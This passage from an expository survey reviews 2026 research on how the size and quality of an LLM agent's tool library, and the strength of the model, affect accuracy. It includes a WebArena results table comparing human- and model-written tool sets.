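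Large tool libraries can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) increased a library from 30 to 240 tools in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell to 34.5% when the prompt included every tool, but never dropped below 53.8% when the model was given a short list for each type of task.

To make these lists, they take a finished run, delete one tool's output, and measure how much less probable the model's own answer becomes. The tools with the largest average effect over many runs stay on the list. In a test with 15 tools, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6% with all of them, 82.9% with a list made this way, and 19.3% with a list chosen by keyword matching against the tool descriptions.

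Large tool libraries cause trouble partly because they contain near-duplicates. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that going from 100 to 500 scientific tools didn't reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. In its example, two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions can crowd the right tool out of the search results, or confuse the model if both appear.

Stronger models don't always benefit from a shorter list of tools. The method in *TRACER* (2026) raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing tools by 4.7 points by showing it only five of 128 tools. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both did best with the full list, which beat the next-best option by 3.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Grok-4.

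### Number, quality and model strength

Web agents normally click and type, but developers can add tools that do several steps in one call, such as searching an online shop. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing sets of such tools on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and the largest set helped most. The table gives success rates without and with the tools.

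| Tools per site | Who made them | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 437 | People | 36.5 → 49.9 | 10.1 → 22.5 |
| 88 | GPT-4o | 39.2 → 37.4 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
| 8 | GPT-5-mini | 52.9 → 50.9 | 24.4 → 28.6 |

Lou and colleagues call the overhead of tools a hidden tax. Token use generally rose with all three tool sets, and rose most with the largest. The agents with 437 tools also took more steps per task, because they had to find, choose and inspect tools before using them. Only the set of eight reduced steps. Adding tools can therefore shorten a run, but only if the agent can find the right one quickly.

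Despite this drawback, the 437 tools raised the success rate of all five models tested. The tools were hand-written, used the websites' own programming interfaces, and covered most of what users wanted to do. But this agent also had the most room to improve. Even with all 437 tools, GPT-5 did slightly worse than it did without tools in the last row's program, which also showed the model screenshots.

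Lou and colleagues isolated tool quality better in a smaller experiment, which kept the program from the last row and changed only which model wrote the tools. On the benchmark's copy of Reddit, GPT-5 succeeded on 47.4% of tasks with no tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o, and 48.2% with its own. GPT-5-nano improved with every set of tools, from 17.5% to between 24.6% and 29.8%. Tools seem to pass on the way the model that wrote them does a task, which helps a weaker model and can hinder a stronger one.

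Retrieval tools showed the opposite pattern in *A-RAG*. Going from one tool to three raised GPT-5-mini's average score by about 7 points and the older GPT-4o-mini's by only about 3. Search and read commands give the agent more choices about what to look at, rather than a ready-made way of answering the question, and a stronger model probably makes those choices better.

The quality of a single search command can matter as much as the number of commands, as GPT-5's gain from a better search engine on BrowseComp-Plus showed. The strength of the model can matter as much too. In *A-RAG*, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini raised the average score of the agent with only semantic search by about 16 points, more than twice as much as GPT-5-mini gained from the extra tools.
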